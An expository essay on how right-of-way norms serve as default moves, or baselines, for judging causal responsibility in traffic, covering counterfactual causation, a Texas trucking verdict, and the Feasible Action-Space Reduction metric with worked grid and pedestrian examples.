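# Right-of-Way Norms as Default Moves for Judging Who Caused What in Traffic

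## What a default move is and why traffic needs one

A default move is the action people expect of a road user in a given situation. People compare this move with what the road user actually did whenever they judge whether one driver, cyclist or pedestrian caused a crash or forced another to brake, swerve or stop. Engineers of automated vehicles, courts and psychologists all make this comparison, though seldom under the same name. The set of default moves used in a comparison, one for each road user, is its baseline.

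*Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) starts from a conflict at a junction. A yellow car slows down because a blue car is entering aggressively, and a red car behind the yellow one has to slow down as well. Most people would say the blue car made the yellow car brake, which assumes that the blue car should have waited. If the blue car had priority and the yellow car faced a give-way sign, the yellow driver did only what the sign requires, and it would be odd to blame the blue driver for the braking. The cars' positions, speeds and timing can be identical in both versions, so we can't say who caused the braking until we settle what the blue car should have done.

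### The counterfactual test on the road

The common test for a cause is counterfactual. We change what one agent did, leave the rest as it was, and see whether the outcome changes. The philosopher David Lewis gave the test its best-known modern form in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) states that, for two distinct events c and e that both happened, e causally depends on c if and only if e would not have happened without c. For example, if a lorry drops a plank and a car bursts a tyre on it, the burst depends on the dropped plank because the tyre would not have burst without it. The test is known to work poorly in cases of overdetermination, where several agents each suffice for the outcome, so changing what any one of them did alone changes nothing. In traffic, the test has problems even without overdetermination.

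"Without the plank" describes a definite situation, a clear road. Lewis wanted the reader to imagine the cause "completely and cleanly excised from history", with nothing resembling it left behind. The blue car's entry into the junction can't be removed so cleanly, because a car that approaches at 30 km/h and does not enter must instead brake hard, brake gently or turn off. Each of these affects other people, and hard braking may cause the car behind to run into it. George and colleagues give this as their main reason for needing a default move. Many formal models of responsibility suit settings in which an agent can choose not to act, but people in traffic are physically in the scene, and not moving or not stopping has effects of its own.

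Current formal work still faces this difficulty. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) evaluates an agent's contribution by how the outcome would change if the agent had acted differently, but a driver could have acted differently in a great many ways. One remedy is to include the alternative in the causal claim. On the contrastive view, a full claim has four places: c rather than c\* caused e rather than e\*. The default move fills the place of c\*. For example, the blue car's entering rather than waiting caused the yellow car to brake rather than drive on. If the alternative were entering half a second earlier, the blue car's choice may have caused nothing, since the yellow car would have braked either way. Schaffer (2010), in *Contrastive causation in the law*, argues that lawyers already reason like this, with lawful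 conduct as the implied alternative.

Whether a driver counts as a cause of a crash can depend on which alternative the driver's conduct is compared with. *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability Under the Negligence Rule* (Shavell, 2024) illustrates this with a model. In the usual legal sense, a speeding driver has caused a crash if it would not have happened at a reasonable speed. Shavell proposes comparing the speeding with not driving at all. In his model, the world can be in one of three states. In the safe state, no harm occurs, whatever the driver does. In the risky state, harm occurs only if the driver takes no care, and in the dangerous state, it occurs even if the driver takes care. A careless driver is therefore a cause only in the risky state if the alternative is careful driving, but in both the risky and dangerous states if the alternative is not driving.

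This difference affects how drivers behave. Let care cost *c*, let the harm be *h*, and let the risky and dangerous states have probabilities *p*<sub>R</sub> and *p*<sub>D</sub>. Suppose a driver who ought to pay is successfully sued only some of the time. The driver then gains from being careful only if the chance of a successful suit exceeds *c*/(*p*<sub>R</sub>*h*) under the usual comparison, or *c*/((*p*<sub>R</sub> + *p*<sub>D</sub>)*h*) under Shavell's. With a cost of 1, a harm of 100, and probabilities of 2 and 3 per cent, the thresholds are 50 and 20 per cent. Shavell's baseline therefore deters more carelessness when proof is hard to obtain. It also makes careless drivers pay for crashes that careful driving would not have prevented, and the case for it rests more on deterrence than on any view of what caused those crashes.

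*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a test of responsibility that needs no default move. A person is responsible for an outcome if they could have taken an action that guaranteed its prevention, whatever anyone else did. In the paper's example, a lorry and a car approach a light that has turned yellow. If the car's driver brakes, the vehicles collide no matter what the lorry driver does. The car's driver is responsible because another action would have guaranteed safety, while the lorry driver had no such action and is not responsible. The test is simple, but it doesn't consider that braking for a yellow light may be just what a driver ought to do. It also clears anyone whose safety measures depend on a little cooperation from others, as nearly everyone's do in traffic.

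### Cause, blame and liability

Most arguments about a crash start with causal responsibility, meaning how much an agent's action contributed to the outcome, but also involve blame or legal liability. Blame also depends on what the person knew, intended and could have foreseen. Legal liability depends on rules about who must pay, and these can apply to people who did nothing at the scene. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, treat causal contribution as necessary but not sufficient for blame or liability.

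The three differed in a crash on an icy Texas interstate in December 2014. Trey Salinas lost control of a pickup, which crossed a 42-foot grass median in about two seconds and collided with an 18-wheeler driven by Shiraz Ali, a trainee with the haulage company Werner. The crash killed a seven-year-old boy and severely injured his mother, brother and sister. Ali was driving at about 50 miles per hour when he braked, which was below the speed limit but, on the evidence, far too fast for the ice. According to expert testimony, he would not have collided with the pickup at 15 miles per hour. The jury assigned 14 per cent of the responsibility to Ali, 16 per cent to Salinas and 70 per cent to other Werner employees.

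The Supreme Court of Texas threw out the verdict in *Werner Enterprises, Inc. v. Blake* (2025). The majority was willing to assume that Ali had driven negligently and that the harm would not have occurred without his negligence, so the counterfactual test went against him. But a plaintiff in Texas must also prove that the negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the majority held that Ali's speed had merely put him at the place of the collision when it happened. It pointed out that the pickup would also have missed him if he had been driving at 100 miles per hour. That is a fair reply to the claim that Ali's speed brought the two vehicles together, since almost any other speed would have kept them apart, but it is less effective against the family's further claim that a slower truck would have hurt them less, because being hit at 100 miles per hour would not have reduced their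 injuries.

Whether Ali deserves blame is a separate question. Neither he nor his trainer had checked the weather before that stretch of the drive, and there was evidence that he had passed three accidents in the previous hour. He testified that traction was good and that he did not remember the accidents. These facts affect how one judges him, but not what his speed did to the pickup. Werner had accepted that it would be legally responsible for Ali's conduct because he was doing his job, although the company itself was not driving.

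### Four kinds of baseline

The default moves in use on the road come mostly from four places: physics, rules, custom and the idea of a careful driver.

The simplest default is to keep one's present speed and direction. George and colleagues compare it to Newton's first law, and anyone with a speed measurement can apply it. For example, a driver who brakes when a car cuts in from the next lane would not have needed to brake if that car had held its course. This default is often a decent forecast too. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) reports that its real-world driving data were heavily biased toward constant velocity. But the default can lead to odd verdicts. In one of the crossings that George and colleagues work through, the car that slows down constrains the other because it stays in the way longer, while speeding up would have cleared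 the path sooner. By the same standard, a driver who runs a red light at a steady speed has done nothing unusual.

A prescribed rule makes stopping the default at a red light. Anyone who has to brake for a driver who runs the light can point to the difference between that default and what the driver did. Rules also give road users different defaults, so that at a give-way line one driver waits and the other drives on.

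Custom sets the default where no rule applies or where people ignore the rules. When traffic on a main road is crawling, drivers in many places each let one car in from the side road before moving ahead. They may have no obligation to do this, but a driver who closes the gap takes away an opening the waiting driver had counted on. Closing the gap therefore constrains the waiting driver when judged against the local custom.

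The careful driver is a hypothetical person who slows down beside parked cars, whatever the posted limit, because a child might step out. In the Texas case, the jury had to consider what "a commercial truck driver using ordinary care" would have foreseen. This default changes with the weather, visibility and traffic, which makes it more sensitive to conditions than a speed limit but also easier to dispute.

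Ali's truck can be held against all four.

| Baseline | Default move for the truck | What Ali did by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Physical persistence | Hold about 50 mph once the pickup leaves its road | Braked to 43–45 mph: gentler than the default |
| Prescribed rule (lane and posted limit) | Stay in lane, at or below the limit | The same as the default |
| Common custom | Uncertain: some 18-wheelers had pulled off the road, other vehicles drove on | No firm verdict |
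| Careful driver | About 15 mph, or off the road altogether | Far too fast; at the default speed, no collision |

The first row also depends on when the comparison begins. Just before the pickup crossed the median, Ali was accelerating at full throttle after slowing down. If the comparison begins then, holding his speed would have been gentler than what he did.

### The usual and the required

Custom and rule often coincide, since most people stop at red lights, and everyday language runs them together. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, separate statistical norms, which describe what happens frequently, from prescriptive norms, which lay down what ought to happen. They suggest that people nevertheless merge the two into a single sense of what is normal, because each is a serviceable guide to the other: what people ought to do is a fair guess at what they will do. Philosophers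 have a stock example in which flowers die because neither the gardener nor the Queen watered them. Most people count only the gardener's neglect as a cause, and they need not decide whether that is because he usually waters the flowers or because it is his job. (Some theories, with roots in H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré's work on the law, make such defaults part of what causation is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* notes.)

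On the road, one often has to choose between custom and rule as the default. In a Pennsylvania case, a driver named Smith testified that he had been travelling at the rate of traffic, which was above the posted limit. His speed was normal by custom but breached his duty under the rule, and a judge writing separately from the majority accepted this. The judge insisted, however, that the breach did not settle causation without evidence that the accident would not have happened if Smith had kept to the limit. The limit thus made his conduct wrongful and also supplied the speed to assume when asking whether the accident would still have happened. If the default had been the speed of the surrounding traffic, there would have been no other speed to consider, because Smith was already driving at the default.

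### Demands on a baseline

George and colleagues, who call their default move the *Move de Rigueur* and use it in a metric of how far one agent reduces another's collision-free options, want the set of default moves to be consistent, meaning that nobody collides if everyone follows it. This has to be checked for all the drivers together. "Drive on" is a sensible default for a car on the main road or a car on the side road considered alone, but the two can collide if both follow it. Persistence therefore fails the requirement whenever two vehicles are on course to meet. A priority rule meets it by assigning "go" to one vehicle and "wait" to the other.

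The easy default is to expect everyone to stand still. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) uses this default in its simulations, where agents move about a grid and can stop at once. It would be a poor default for a motorway. George and colleagues (2025) contrast a shopper who stands in a supermarket aisle to look at the shelves, which is acceptable, with a driver who stops in a high-speed lane. A default therefore has to fit its context, and the more closely defaults match their contexts, the more of them someone has to define. George and colleagues concede that defining them for all possible scenarios is far from trivial.

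Their analysis also assumes that all agents know their own default moves. Without that assumption, it is hard to see why a departure from the default should count against anyone, at least when judging blame rather than cause. Unwritten local customs fit this assumption poorly because visitors may not know them. George and colleagues raise the same objection to schemes that prescribe a correct response for every vehicle. Where automated and human-driven cars share the road, some drivers will not know the response, and others will be unable to carry it out.

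That last possibility concerns human ability, which limits what anyone can reasonably expect. If drivers have learned to stop at a certain junction, driving straight through it is a bad default, however well it fits with the others. In the Texas crash, the family's own expert found that Ali had reacted within half a second of seeing the pickup enter the median, and did not criticize his reaction. A baseline that required him to steer clear in the remaining second and a half would be stricter than the expert was. If he departed from any reasonable default, he did so in the miles before the pickup left its lane.

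## Two cars on one lane, judged against three default moves

On a grid, one can count every move open to a car and work out exactly how much a verdict depends on the default move. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) define their metric on such a grid in *Measuring Causal Responsibility in Multi-Agent Spatial Interactions with Feasible Action-Space Reduction*, the preprint of their paper about the yellow, blue and red cars. They start from the idea that anyone who takes away another road user's safe options bears some causal responsibility for that road user's position and safety. Their metric, Feasible Action-Space Reduction (FeAR), starts with the safe moves another agent would have had if the first agent had made its default move. FeAR is the share of those moves that the first agent's actual move removes.

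### Counting safe moves

Each agent on the grid has 17 actions. It can stay where it is or move one to four cells left, right, up or down, and the number of cells represents its speed. All agents choose at once. When two collide, both stop in the last safe cell they occupied. Trying to leave the map also counts as a collision. An action is feasible if it causes no collision, given the other agents' actions.

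To score agent *i*'s effect on agent *j*, one counts *j*'s feasible actions twice. Let *n* be the count when everyone does what they actually did, and *n*<sub>0</sub> the count when *i* makes its default move instead and the others act as before. Then

FeAR<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> = (*n*<sub>0</sub> − *n*) / *n*<sub>0</sub>

A score of 1 means that *i* left *j* no safe moves, and 0 means that *i* left as many as its default would have. Positive scores are assertive and negative ones courteous. George and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when *n*<sub>0</sub> is zero, and they clip the result to the range from −1 to 1. Between two different agents, the clipping only affects courteous scores, because *i* cannot take away more safe moves than its default would have left. For example, if a car's default would leave its neighbour one safe move, the car scores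 −1 whether it leaves two or seven.

An agent also has a FeAR score for itself, which measures something different from its scores towards others. It is the number of feasible actions the agent has, divided by the number it would have if everyone else made their default moves, capped at 1. The agent's own choice does not affect it. George and colleagues suggest reading this score as Feasible Action-Space *Remaining*. A score of 0.75 towards another car means the agent has taken away three quarters of that car's moves, whereas a score of 0.75 towards itself means the others have left it three quarters of its own.

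A set of *Moves de Rigueur* must prevent collisions when everyone follows it, and it must leave anyone who follows it with zero responsibility towards others. The formula always meets the second requirement, because *n* and *n*<sub>0</sub> are equal when a car makes its default move. Such a car therefore has zero responsibility even towards a car that it hits.

### One lane, three baselines

Two cars stand on a single lane that runs from left to right, with one empty cell between them. The rear car has two free cells behind it before the map ends, and the front car has at least four ahead. George and colleagues judge the cars against three baselines: both stay, both move one cell right, or both move two cells right. They compare the one-cell baseline to the norm on a lane where cars should not stop in the middle. The two-cell baseline is the same norm at a higher speed. None of the three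 leads to a collision if both cars follow it.

A car that advances leaves more room for the car behind it and less for the car in front. If the rear car stays, the front car has six feasible moves: back up one cell, stay, or advance by one to four. If the rear car advances one cell, the front car can no longer back up, and if the rear car advances two, the front car can't stay either. When the front car advances, the rear car has more feasible moves.

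| Default for both cars | Safe moves left to the front car by the rear car's default | Safe moves left to the rear car by the front car's default |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 6 | 4 |
| One cell right | 5 | 5 |
| Two cells right | 4 | 6 |

Suppose both cars actually move one cell right. Each then has five feasible moves, whatever the baseline. Under "stay", the rear car scores (6 − 5)/6, or +0.17, towards the front car. Its score is 0 under "one cell right" and (4 − 5)/4, or −0.25, under "two cells right". The next table gives these scores and those for two other pairs of moves, one where the cars move towards each other and collide and one where they move apart.

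| What the cars do | Influence | Stay | One cell right | Two cells right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both move one cell right | Rear on front | +0.17 | 0 | −0.25 |
| | Front on rear | −0.25 | 0 | +0.17 |
| Each moves one cell towards the other: collision | Rear on front | +0.17 | 0 | −0.25 |
| | Front on rear | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| Each moves one cell away from the other | Rear on front | −0.17 | −0.40 | −0.75 |
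| | Front on rear | −0.25 | 0 | +0.17 |

When both cars move right, nothing goes wrong, but the two drivers swap roles as the baseline changes. In a queue where cars ought to stand, the rear driver crowds the car ahead, and the front driver kindly makes room. On a road where cars ought to go faster, the rear driver hangs back, and the front driver holds up traffic. Most drivers would recognize both descriptions, but the bottom row is harder to accept. There, the rear car backs away, and the front car still counts as assertive because it moves forward more slowly than expected, even though the rear driver has no apparent use for the extra room.

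In the collision, the front car reverses into the gap as the rear car advances into it. Under "stay", both cars are assertive, so both bear some responsibility. Under "one cell right", the rear car has done what it should, and only the front car is responsible. Under "two cells right", the front car's score rises to 0.50, and the rear car counts as courteous even though it took part in the crash. The front car's reversing is assertive under all three norms, so the choice of norm only affects whether the rear car shares responsibility.

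The ordinary counterfactual test gives the same division. If both cars should have stayed, either could have prevented the collision by staying. If both should have moved one cell right, the rear car was already following its default, so holding it to that default changes nothing. If both should have moved two cells right, the rear car would still have hit the reversing car by following its default. In all three cases, the front car would have prevented the crash by following its default.

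The sizes of the scores deserve less trust than their signs. Under "stay", the front car scores 0.25 and the rear car 0.17, although each moved one cell into the same gap. The difference comes from the edge of the map. With only two free cells behind it, the rear car starts with four safe moves, and losing one costs it a quarter. If it had four free cells behind it, it would start with six, and both cars would score 0.17. Nor are the scores shares of a whole, since they need not add up to 1. The cars' scores for themselves in this collision are 0.75 for the rear car, which keeps three of four moves, and 0.83 for the front car, which keeps five of six. (The preprint's text attaches these two figures to the opposite cars.)

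### A car caught between two others

George and colleagues then add a third car at a junction. Two cars approach from the left, one behind the other, and a third comes from above. The default is for every car to stay. The middle car is between the rear car and the crossing car, and small changes in what the three cars do determine whether it crashes and with which car. The published version of the paper labels the five cases as follows.

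| Rear car | Middle car | Car from above | Collision | Rear on middle | From above on middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves fewer than four cells | Stays | Crosses | None | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Four cells | Stays | Crosses | Rear and middle | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Four cells | One cell | Crosses | None | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Four cells | Two cells | Crosses | Middle and car from above | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Four cells | Two cells | Stays | None | 0.4 | 0.0 |

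In the three middle rows, the rear car and the crossing car keep the same scores whether the middle car gets hit from behind, slips through unharmed or runs into the crossing car. FeAR counts all the moves the middle car could have made, so the move it did make doesn't affect the others' scores. George and colleagues accept this, since they attribute responsibility for an agent's state and safety, not for a particular event. That suits a near miss, where somebody was in danger but nothing happened. It suits a court less well, because the rear car scores 0.7 for a side collision in which it touched neither car. That score is partly defensible, though, because a driver with a fast car right behind may well pull forward into danger.

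In the last row the rear car does the same as before, but its score falls to 0.4. The crossing car has waited, which gives the middle car more safe moves, so the rear car removes a smaller share of them. A driver's responsibility therefore depends partly on how courteously another driver behaves. By pulling forward two cells, the middle car is courteous to the car behind and assertive, at +0.2, towards the car from above.

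All of this assumes that no road has priority. George and colleagues also give two baselines in which one road does. In the first, both cars on the horizontal road should move two cells right while the car from above stays. In the second, the horizontal cars should stay while the car from above moves two cells down. For the side collision, the definition is enough to work out how these baselines affect the scores of the two cars that hit each other, because an agent's score towards another depends on its own default but not on anyone else's.

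| Baseline | Middle car on car from above | Car from above on middle car |
|---|---|---|
| All stay | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Horizontal road has priority | 0 | +0.6 |
| Road from above has priority | +0.2 | 0, if it moved the prescribed two cells |

With no priority, both drivers contribute, and the one from above contributes more. If either road is given priority, its driver no longer counts as a contributor, and the other driver's score doesn't change. The rear car keeps its score of 0.7 if the road from above has priority, because its default is still to stay. If the horizontal road has priority, the rear car's move of four cells must be compared with a default of two.

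### Two agents blocking the same move

FeAR's counterfactual changes one agent at a time, so it fails in cases of overdetermination, where either of two agents would be enough to block a move. George and colleagues took up this problem in 2026 with a scene in which a robot crosses the paths of seven pedestrians and collides with four of them. The robot and one pedestrian both block the same two moves of another pedestrian. If either had stayed still, the other would still have blocked those moves, so each scores zero. FeAR therefore assigns the robot no responsibility towards two of the four people it hits.

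The remedy is to assume that several agents make their default moves at once. For a group *G*, *n*<sub>0</sub> becomes the number of safe moves that *j* would have if every member of *G* made its default move and everyone else acted as before. The rest of the formula stays the same, except that George and colleagues drop the clipping. The robot and the pedestrian together have a positive score, because the two blocked moves become safe again when both stand still.

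George and colleagues use this to separate several kinds of assertive influence. An agent has *solo* influence if its individual score is positive. Agents have *coupled* influence if each scores zero alone but the group scores above zero, like the robot and the pedestrian. *Mediated* influence falls between these, as in their example of three agents moving towards one another. Agent 1 alone removes one of agent 2's moves and agent 3 alone removes none, but together they remove two. Agent 1 therefore blocks one move by itself and another jointly with agent 3. Agent 3's influence becomes visible only once agent 1 is out of the way. Other agents can also mediate a group's coupled influence.

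With many agents there are many possible groups, and blaming everyone in the largest would sweep in people who did nothing. George and colleagues therefore rank the agents in tiers, with a separate ranking for each affected agent:

1. Drop every agent whose individual score is negative, as courteous.
2. Put each agent with solo influence in the top tier and take it off the list. Then search the remaining agents for pairs that have an influence together, then for threes, and so on, adding each group found to the same tier.
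3. Set everyone in the top tier to their default moves and search again. Agents or groups that now add to the reduction form the next tier.
4. Repeat until a search finds nobody.

In a worked example with seven agents, agent 6 has solo influence on agent 1, and agents 2 and 3 have coupled influence, so these three share the top tier. Agent 4 comes next, and agents 5 and 7, which matter only as a pair, come last. The ranking doesn't reflect how many moves each agent blocks, so an agent that blocks a single move alone ranks the same as a pair that jointly blocks several.

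In the robot scene, the robot is assertive towards three pedestrians according to individual scores and towards all seven according to the tiers. For two pedestrians at the edge of the scene, the individual scores identify nobody, while the tiers identify two agents each. George and colleagues also compare the tiers with Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a joint result that gives each agent its average contribution over every order in which the group could have formed. The tier and Shapley rankings agree closely, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) of at least 0.93 for every affected agent. The correlation between individual scores and tiers drops as low as 0.42.

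They then simulated a junction with eight agents in three scenarios, running each 50 times for five steps to get 250 cases. In the aggressive scenario, agents start in random places and push across the junction. In the directed scenario, they start from fixed places on the left, cross gently to the right and slow down. In the random scenario, they start from those same fixed places and move in any direction. The tiers identified the most additional assertive agents in the aggressive scenario and the fewest in the random one, and the number fell as the affected agent got farther from the others. The tiers can never identify fewer agents than the individual scores, because every agent with solo influence automatically enters the top tier. The differences between scenarios are more informative, but the aggressive agents also started from different places, so aggression may not fully explain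 them.

### Standing still as the norm

The default move in these simulations is to stay still, so no one has to decide who goes first. With this default, an agent can count as assertive only if it moves or tries to move.

If the norm in the directed scenario were to cross gently to the right, as the agents there largely do, an agent that followed it would have no solo influence, and adding it to a group would change nothing, because its default and actual moves would be the same. It could never appear in any tier. The number of assertive agents at the junction therefore depends on using stillness as the default, and another norm could lower that number even if every agent drove the same way.

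In the 2023 paper, George and colleagues generated 10,000 random situations with four cars on a lane ten cells long, where each car could stay or move up to four cells right. They then picked out the situation whose scores had the largest sum of squares. In it, the three rear cars each move four cells, the front car also moves, and no cars collide. Although this looks like ordinary flowing traffic, all of the cars count as strongly assertive towards those ahead and courteous towards those behind. If the norm were to move four cells, the three rear cars would score zero towards everyone.

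The norm also decides whether the group version can close a gap in responsibility. Suppose the robot and the pedestrian block the same two moves, but the pedestrian's default was to walk exactly where they walked. Setting both to their defaults then frees neither move, because the pedestrian still blocks the way. The pair scores zero, and no larger group that includes them will bring those moves back. This is defensible, since the blocked person would have lost the two moves even if the robot had behaved perfectly, but it is an uncomfortable result if the robot then runs into that person.

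Pedestrians might reasonably object to the stillness norm too. In the robot scene, one pedestrian has solo influence on the robot and two more have coupled influence, only because they were walking. If pedestrians had priority over robots, their default would be to keep walking, and only the robot would wait by default.

### What the count leaves out

Every feasible action counts the same in FeAR. In the two-car lane, the rear car's safe moves include backing up one or two cells. Few drivers in a queue would regard these as real options, yet losing one of them counts as much as losing the chance to drive on. The metric also doesn't account for how likely an action is. A more realistic version could give reversing less weight, but someone would then have to choose the weights as well as the default moves.

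FeAR also covers a single instant and ignores how the cars got into their positions and what the drivers knew. For the lorry on the icy Texas interstate, an instant beginning when the pickup entered the median would leave out the miles driven too fast. A driver who has boxed someone in over several seconds may score zero for staying put in the last second. George and colleagues extended the metric to continuous movement in 2025, so it no longer needs cells or fixed steps.

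The computation grows exponentially with the number of agents, which George and colleagues say makes the 2023 version impractical in real time. They suggest training a model to approximate the scores. Group scores add to the computation, because Shapley values for seven agents acting on an eighth require 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, combinations, and those for twenty agents require more than a million. The tiers can reduce this work by removing agents along the way. George and colleagues suggest using the group metric to search large sets of traffic data for troubling cases that people can then examine properly. That seems sensible, since the metric doesn't take intentions into account.

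Someone still has to write the default moves. George and colleagues mention norm synthesis, which generates rules automatically, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as possible ways to produce defaults that don't conflict. They tested the metric on worked cases chosen to check their intuitions. These cases show only that the scores change with the norm, not which norm is right.

### Methods that need no written default

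Other methods replace what a driver did with whatever would have been safest. In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide the record of a crash into steps. At each step, they let one group of vehicles act as safely as possible while the rest repeat what they did, and from the next step on every vehicle acts as safely as possible. They calculate the chance of a crash for every such group, add it up over the steps and divide the result among the vehicles by Shapley value, scaled so that the shares sum to 1.

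They tried this on three crashes from US government records, rebuilt in a driving simulator. In one, a car hits a stationary pedestrian while another car drives alongside, and the car that hits the pedestrian gets all the responsibility. In another, a car making a U-turn collides with an oncoming motorcycle, and each gets half the responsibility because either could have prevented the collision by stopping. In the third, a car leaving a petrol station merges into the path of a truck and gets all the responsibility.

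The equal split in the U-turn crash is expected without a right-of-way rule. If the driver making the U-turn had to give way, the motorcyclist's default would be to ride on, and a comparison with that default would leave the driver solely responsible. The truck in the third crash does not share responsibility in this way because, as Niu and colleagues explain, its only possible action in every counterfactual world was to keep cruising in its lane. The motorcycle, however, could stop. No stated rule gives traffic on the main road priority, but leaving braking off the truck's list of actions has much the same effect.

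Their method looks at the ten seconds before a crash, which seems to be more history than FeAR uses, but in these experiments only the last step at which the crash was avoidable affects anyone's score. This is because every action succeeds with certainty and everyone is assumed to drive perfectly after the step in question, so earlier mistakes add nothing as long as perfect driving could still have prevented the crash. Computation time is also a problem, since the two-vehicle crashes took 3 seconds or less but the three-vehicle crash took 88. To save time, Niu and colleagues propose first picking out the vehicles that could each have lowered the risk on their own. But in a case of overdetermination no vehicle could have done so, and the shortcut would leave nobody to hold responsible.

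Either car could have avoided the collision by staying put, so Niu and colleagues' method would give each half the responsibility. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* instead looks for an action that would have guaranteed safety whatever the other driver did. Its test would pick out only the front car, which could have stayed clear of every move open to the rear car by driving four cells forward. The rear car had no such action, because the front car could have reversed four cells. Neither method uses a norm to set a default move, and they disagree about who caused the collision.

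Ability can matter more than conduct in these methods. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* considers two automated cars approaching an uncontrolled junction in snow. If neither brakes, they crash. If they brake, the first fails to stop with a probability of 0.2 and the second with a probability of 0.6. Suppose neither brakes. The crash is then certain, whereas it would have had a probability of 0.6 if only the second car had braked, 0.2 if only the first had, and 0.12 if both had. The Shapley calculation gives the first car

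½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

and the second car 0.24. Both did the same thing, but the car with the better chance of stopping gets more than twice the responsibility. This makes sense if the question is who could have done most to prevent the crash. It is less attractive if the second car stops badly because its owner neglected the tyres. A rule giving the first car priority would point the other way, as its default would be to drive on.

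Another approach is to learn responsibility from how people drive. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* trains a neural network to do this, but the driving data was biased towards constant velocity, so the resulting allocations varied little. The paper proposes adding road signs, among other things, in future work. Without them, the network has to infer from movement alone whether a waiting driver faces a give-way sign or is being polite.

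*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026), a system that trains automated vehicles to merge onto a motorway, measures how one vehicle influences another. It compares the second vehicle's predicted response to the first's actual action with its average predicted response to all five actions the first could have taken: changing lane to either side, speeding up, slowing down and holding speed. The average is meant to avoid choosing one alternative arbitrarily. But it is still a baseline, and an odd one for a motorway, because it gives each lane change as much weight as holding speed. To assign responsibility, *CARGO* instead counts only the risk that a vehicle adds beyond what it would have caused under a "safe reference policy", which again requires someone to specify how a vehicle should merge.

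## Head-on encounters under yielding, unyielding and keep-left norms

People who meet head-on can slow down by any amount and step aside at any angle, which a grid with 17 moves can't represent. In their 2025 version of FeAR, George and colleagues let agents accelerate in any direction and computed some default moves from a model of how pedestrians avoid one another. A norm such as "keep left" then becomes a setting in the model, and changing the setting shows how the same encounter would be judged under another norm.

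### Measuring safe accelerations

An action is now an acceleration, which has a size and a direction. Each agent chooses one and keeps it for a short time window. To find which accelerations are safe for an agent, George and colleagues plot them all with size on one axis and direction on the other, then divide the plot into equal rectangles. A rectangle is feasible only if no acceleration in it leads to a collision, given what the other agents do. The total area of the feasible rectangles replaces the number of safe moves in the FeAR formula.

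For example, a robot makes a U-turn in front of a pedestrian, who slows down. The default for both is to hold speed and direction. The robot's turn leaves the pedestrian 30 per cent less area than the default would, so the robot scores +0.3. By slowing down, the pedestrian gives the robot 10 per cent more area and scores −0.1.

The chart gives gentle accelerations extra weight. Accelerations up to half the maximum fill half of the chart, but lead to only a quarter of the area the agent could reach by the end of the window. This weighting is a side effect of the chart's axes, though it may be sensible, since people prefer small adjustments to emergency stops. The agents also have no front or back, so they can sidestep like pedestrians. George and colleagues say a version for vehicles would have to include orientation.

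The default move of keeping one's speed and direction now means zero acceleration. The other defaults come from the social force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995. In this model, pedestrians move as if repelled by one another and attracted to a goal. In the version George and colleagues use, the repulsion weakens with distance and stops beyond a set range. A second force draws each agent back to its desired speed, and an optional third force draws it towards a lane. The model can still produce collisions, so anyone who takes defaults from it has to check that they are consistent in each scene.

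### One agent meets two

In the main example, agent 1 heads towards agents 2 and 3, who are coming the other way as a pair. Agent 2 is on agent 1's left and agent 3 is on its right. George and colleagues compute three sets of moves:

- **Yielding:** No lane attracts anyone. Agents 2 and 3 move apart, agent 2 to its own right and agent 3 to its own left, and agent 1 slows down between them.
- **Unyielding:** Each agent's present line attracts it, so all three change speed and direction less.
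- **Keep left:** A lane to each agent's own left attracts it strongly. Agent 1 swerves to its left, and agents 2 and 3 both move to theirs.

Each set can be what the agents do or what the norm expects of them, which gives nine combinations. In the three where the two match, every score is zero. The table shows the signs for the other six, where a plus means assertive and a minus means courteous.

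| What the agents do | Norm | 1 towards 2 | 1 towards 3 | 2 towards 1 | 3 towards 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | Unyielding | − | − | − | − |
| Yield | Keep left | − | + | + | + |
| Don't yield | Yielding | + | + | + | + |
| Don't yield | Keep left | − | + | + | + |
| Keep left | Yielding | + | + | − | + |
| Keep left | Unyielding | + | + | − | + |

The first and third rows are easy to understand. Making room is a favour when people normally hold their course, and holding course takes room away from the other person when people normally make room.

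Agent 2 is the clearest example of the norm's effect. When the agents yield, it steps to its right. This is courteous under the unyielding norm but assertive under the keep-left norm, because it puts agent 2 where agent 1 should be passing. Agent 3 steps to the correct side but is still assertive, because it doesn't step as far as the model's default. Unlike an ordinary rule to keep left, a computed default always includes a distance, and someone has to choose the settings that determine it.

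Agent 1's scores under the keep-left norm are less convincing. Agent 1 should have moved left and didn't, yet it counts as courteous towards agent 2. This is because the space it failed to move into is on agent 2's side, so agent 2 has more options than if agent 1 had moved, though agent 2 should have been leaving that side anyway.

In the last two rows, all three agents keep left, yet agent 3 counts as assertive towards agent 1. George and colleagues explain that if agent 3 had made the smaller swerve that either norm expects, agent 2 would have run into it. Both would have stopped partway, leaving agent 1 more room. Similarly, agent 1 counts as assertive towards agent 3 because, if it had gone straight on, it would have hit agent 2 and stopped agent 2 from crowding agent 3. Agents 1 and 3 therefore each get a positive score for avoiding a crash with agent 2 that would have benefited the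 other.

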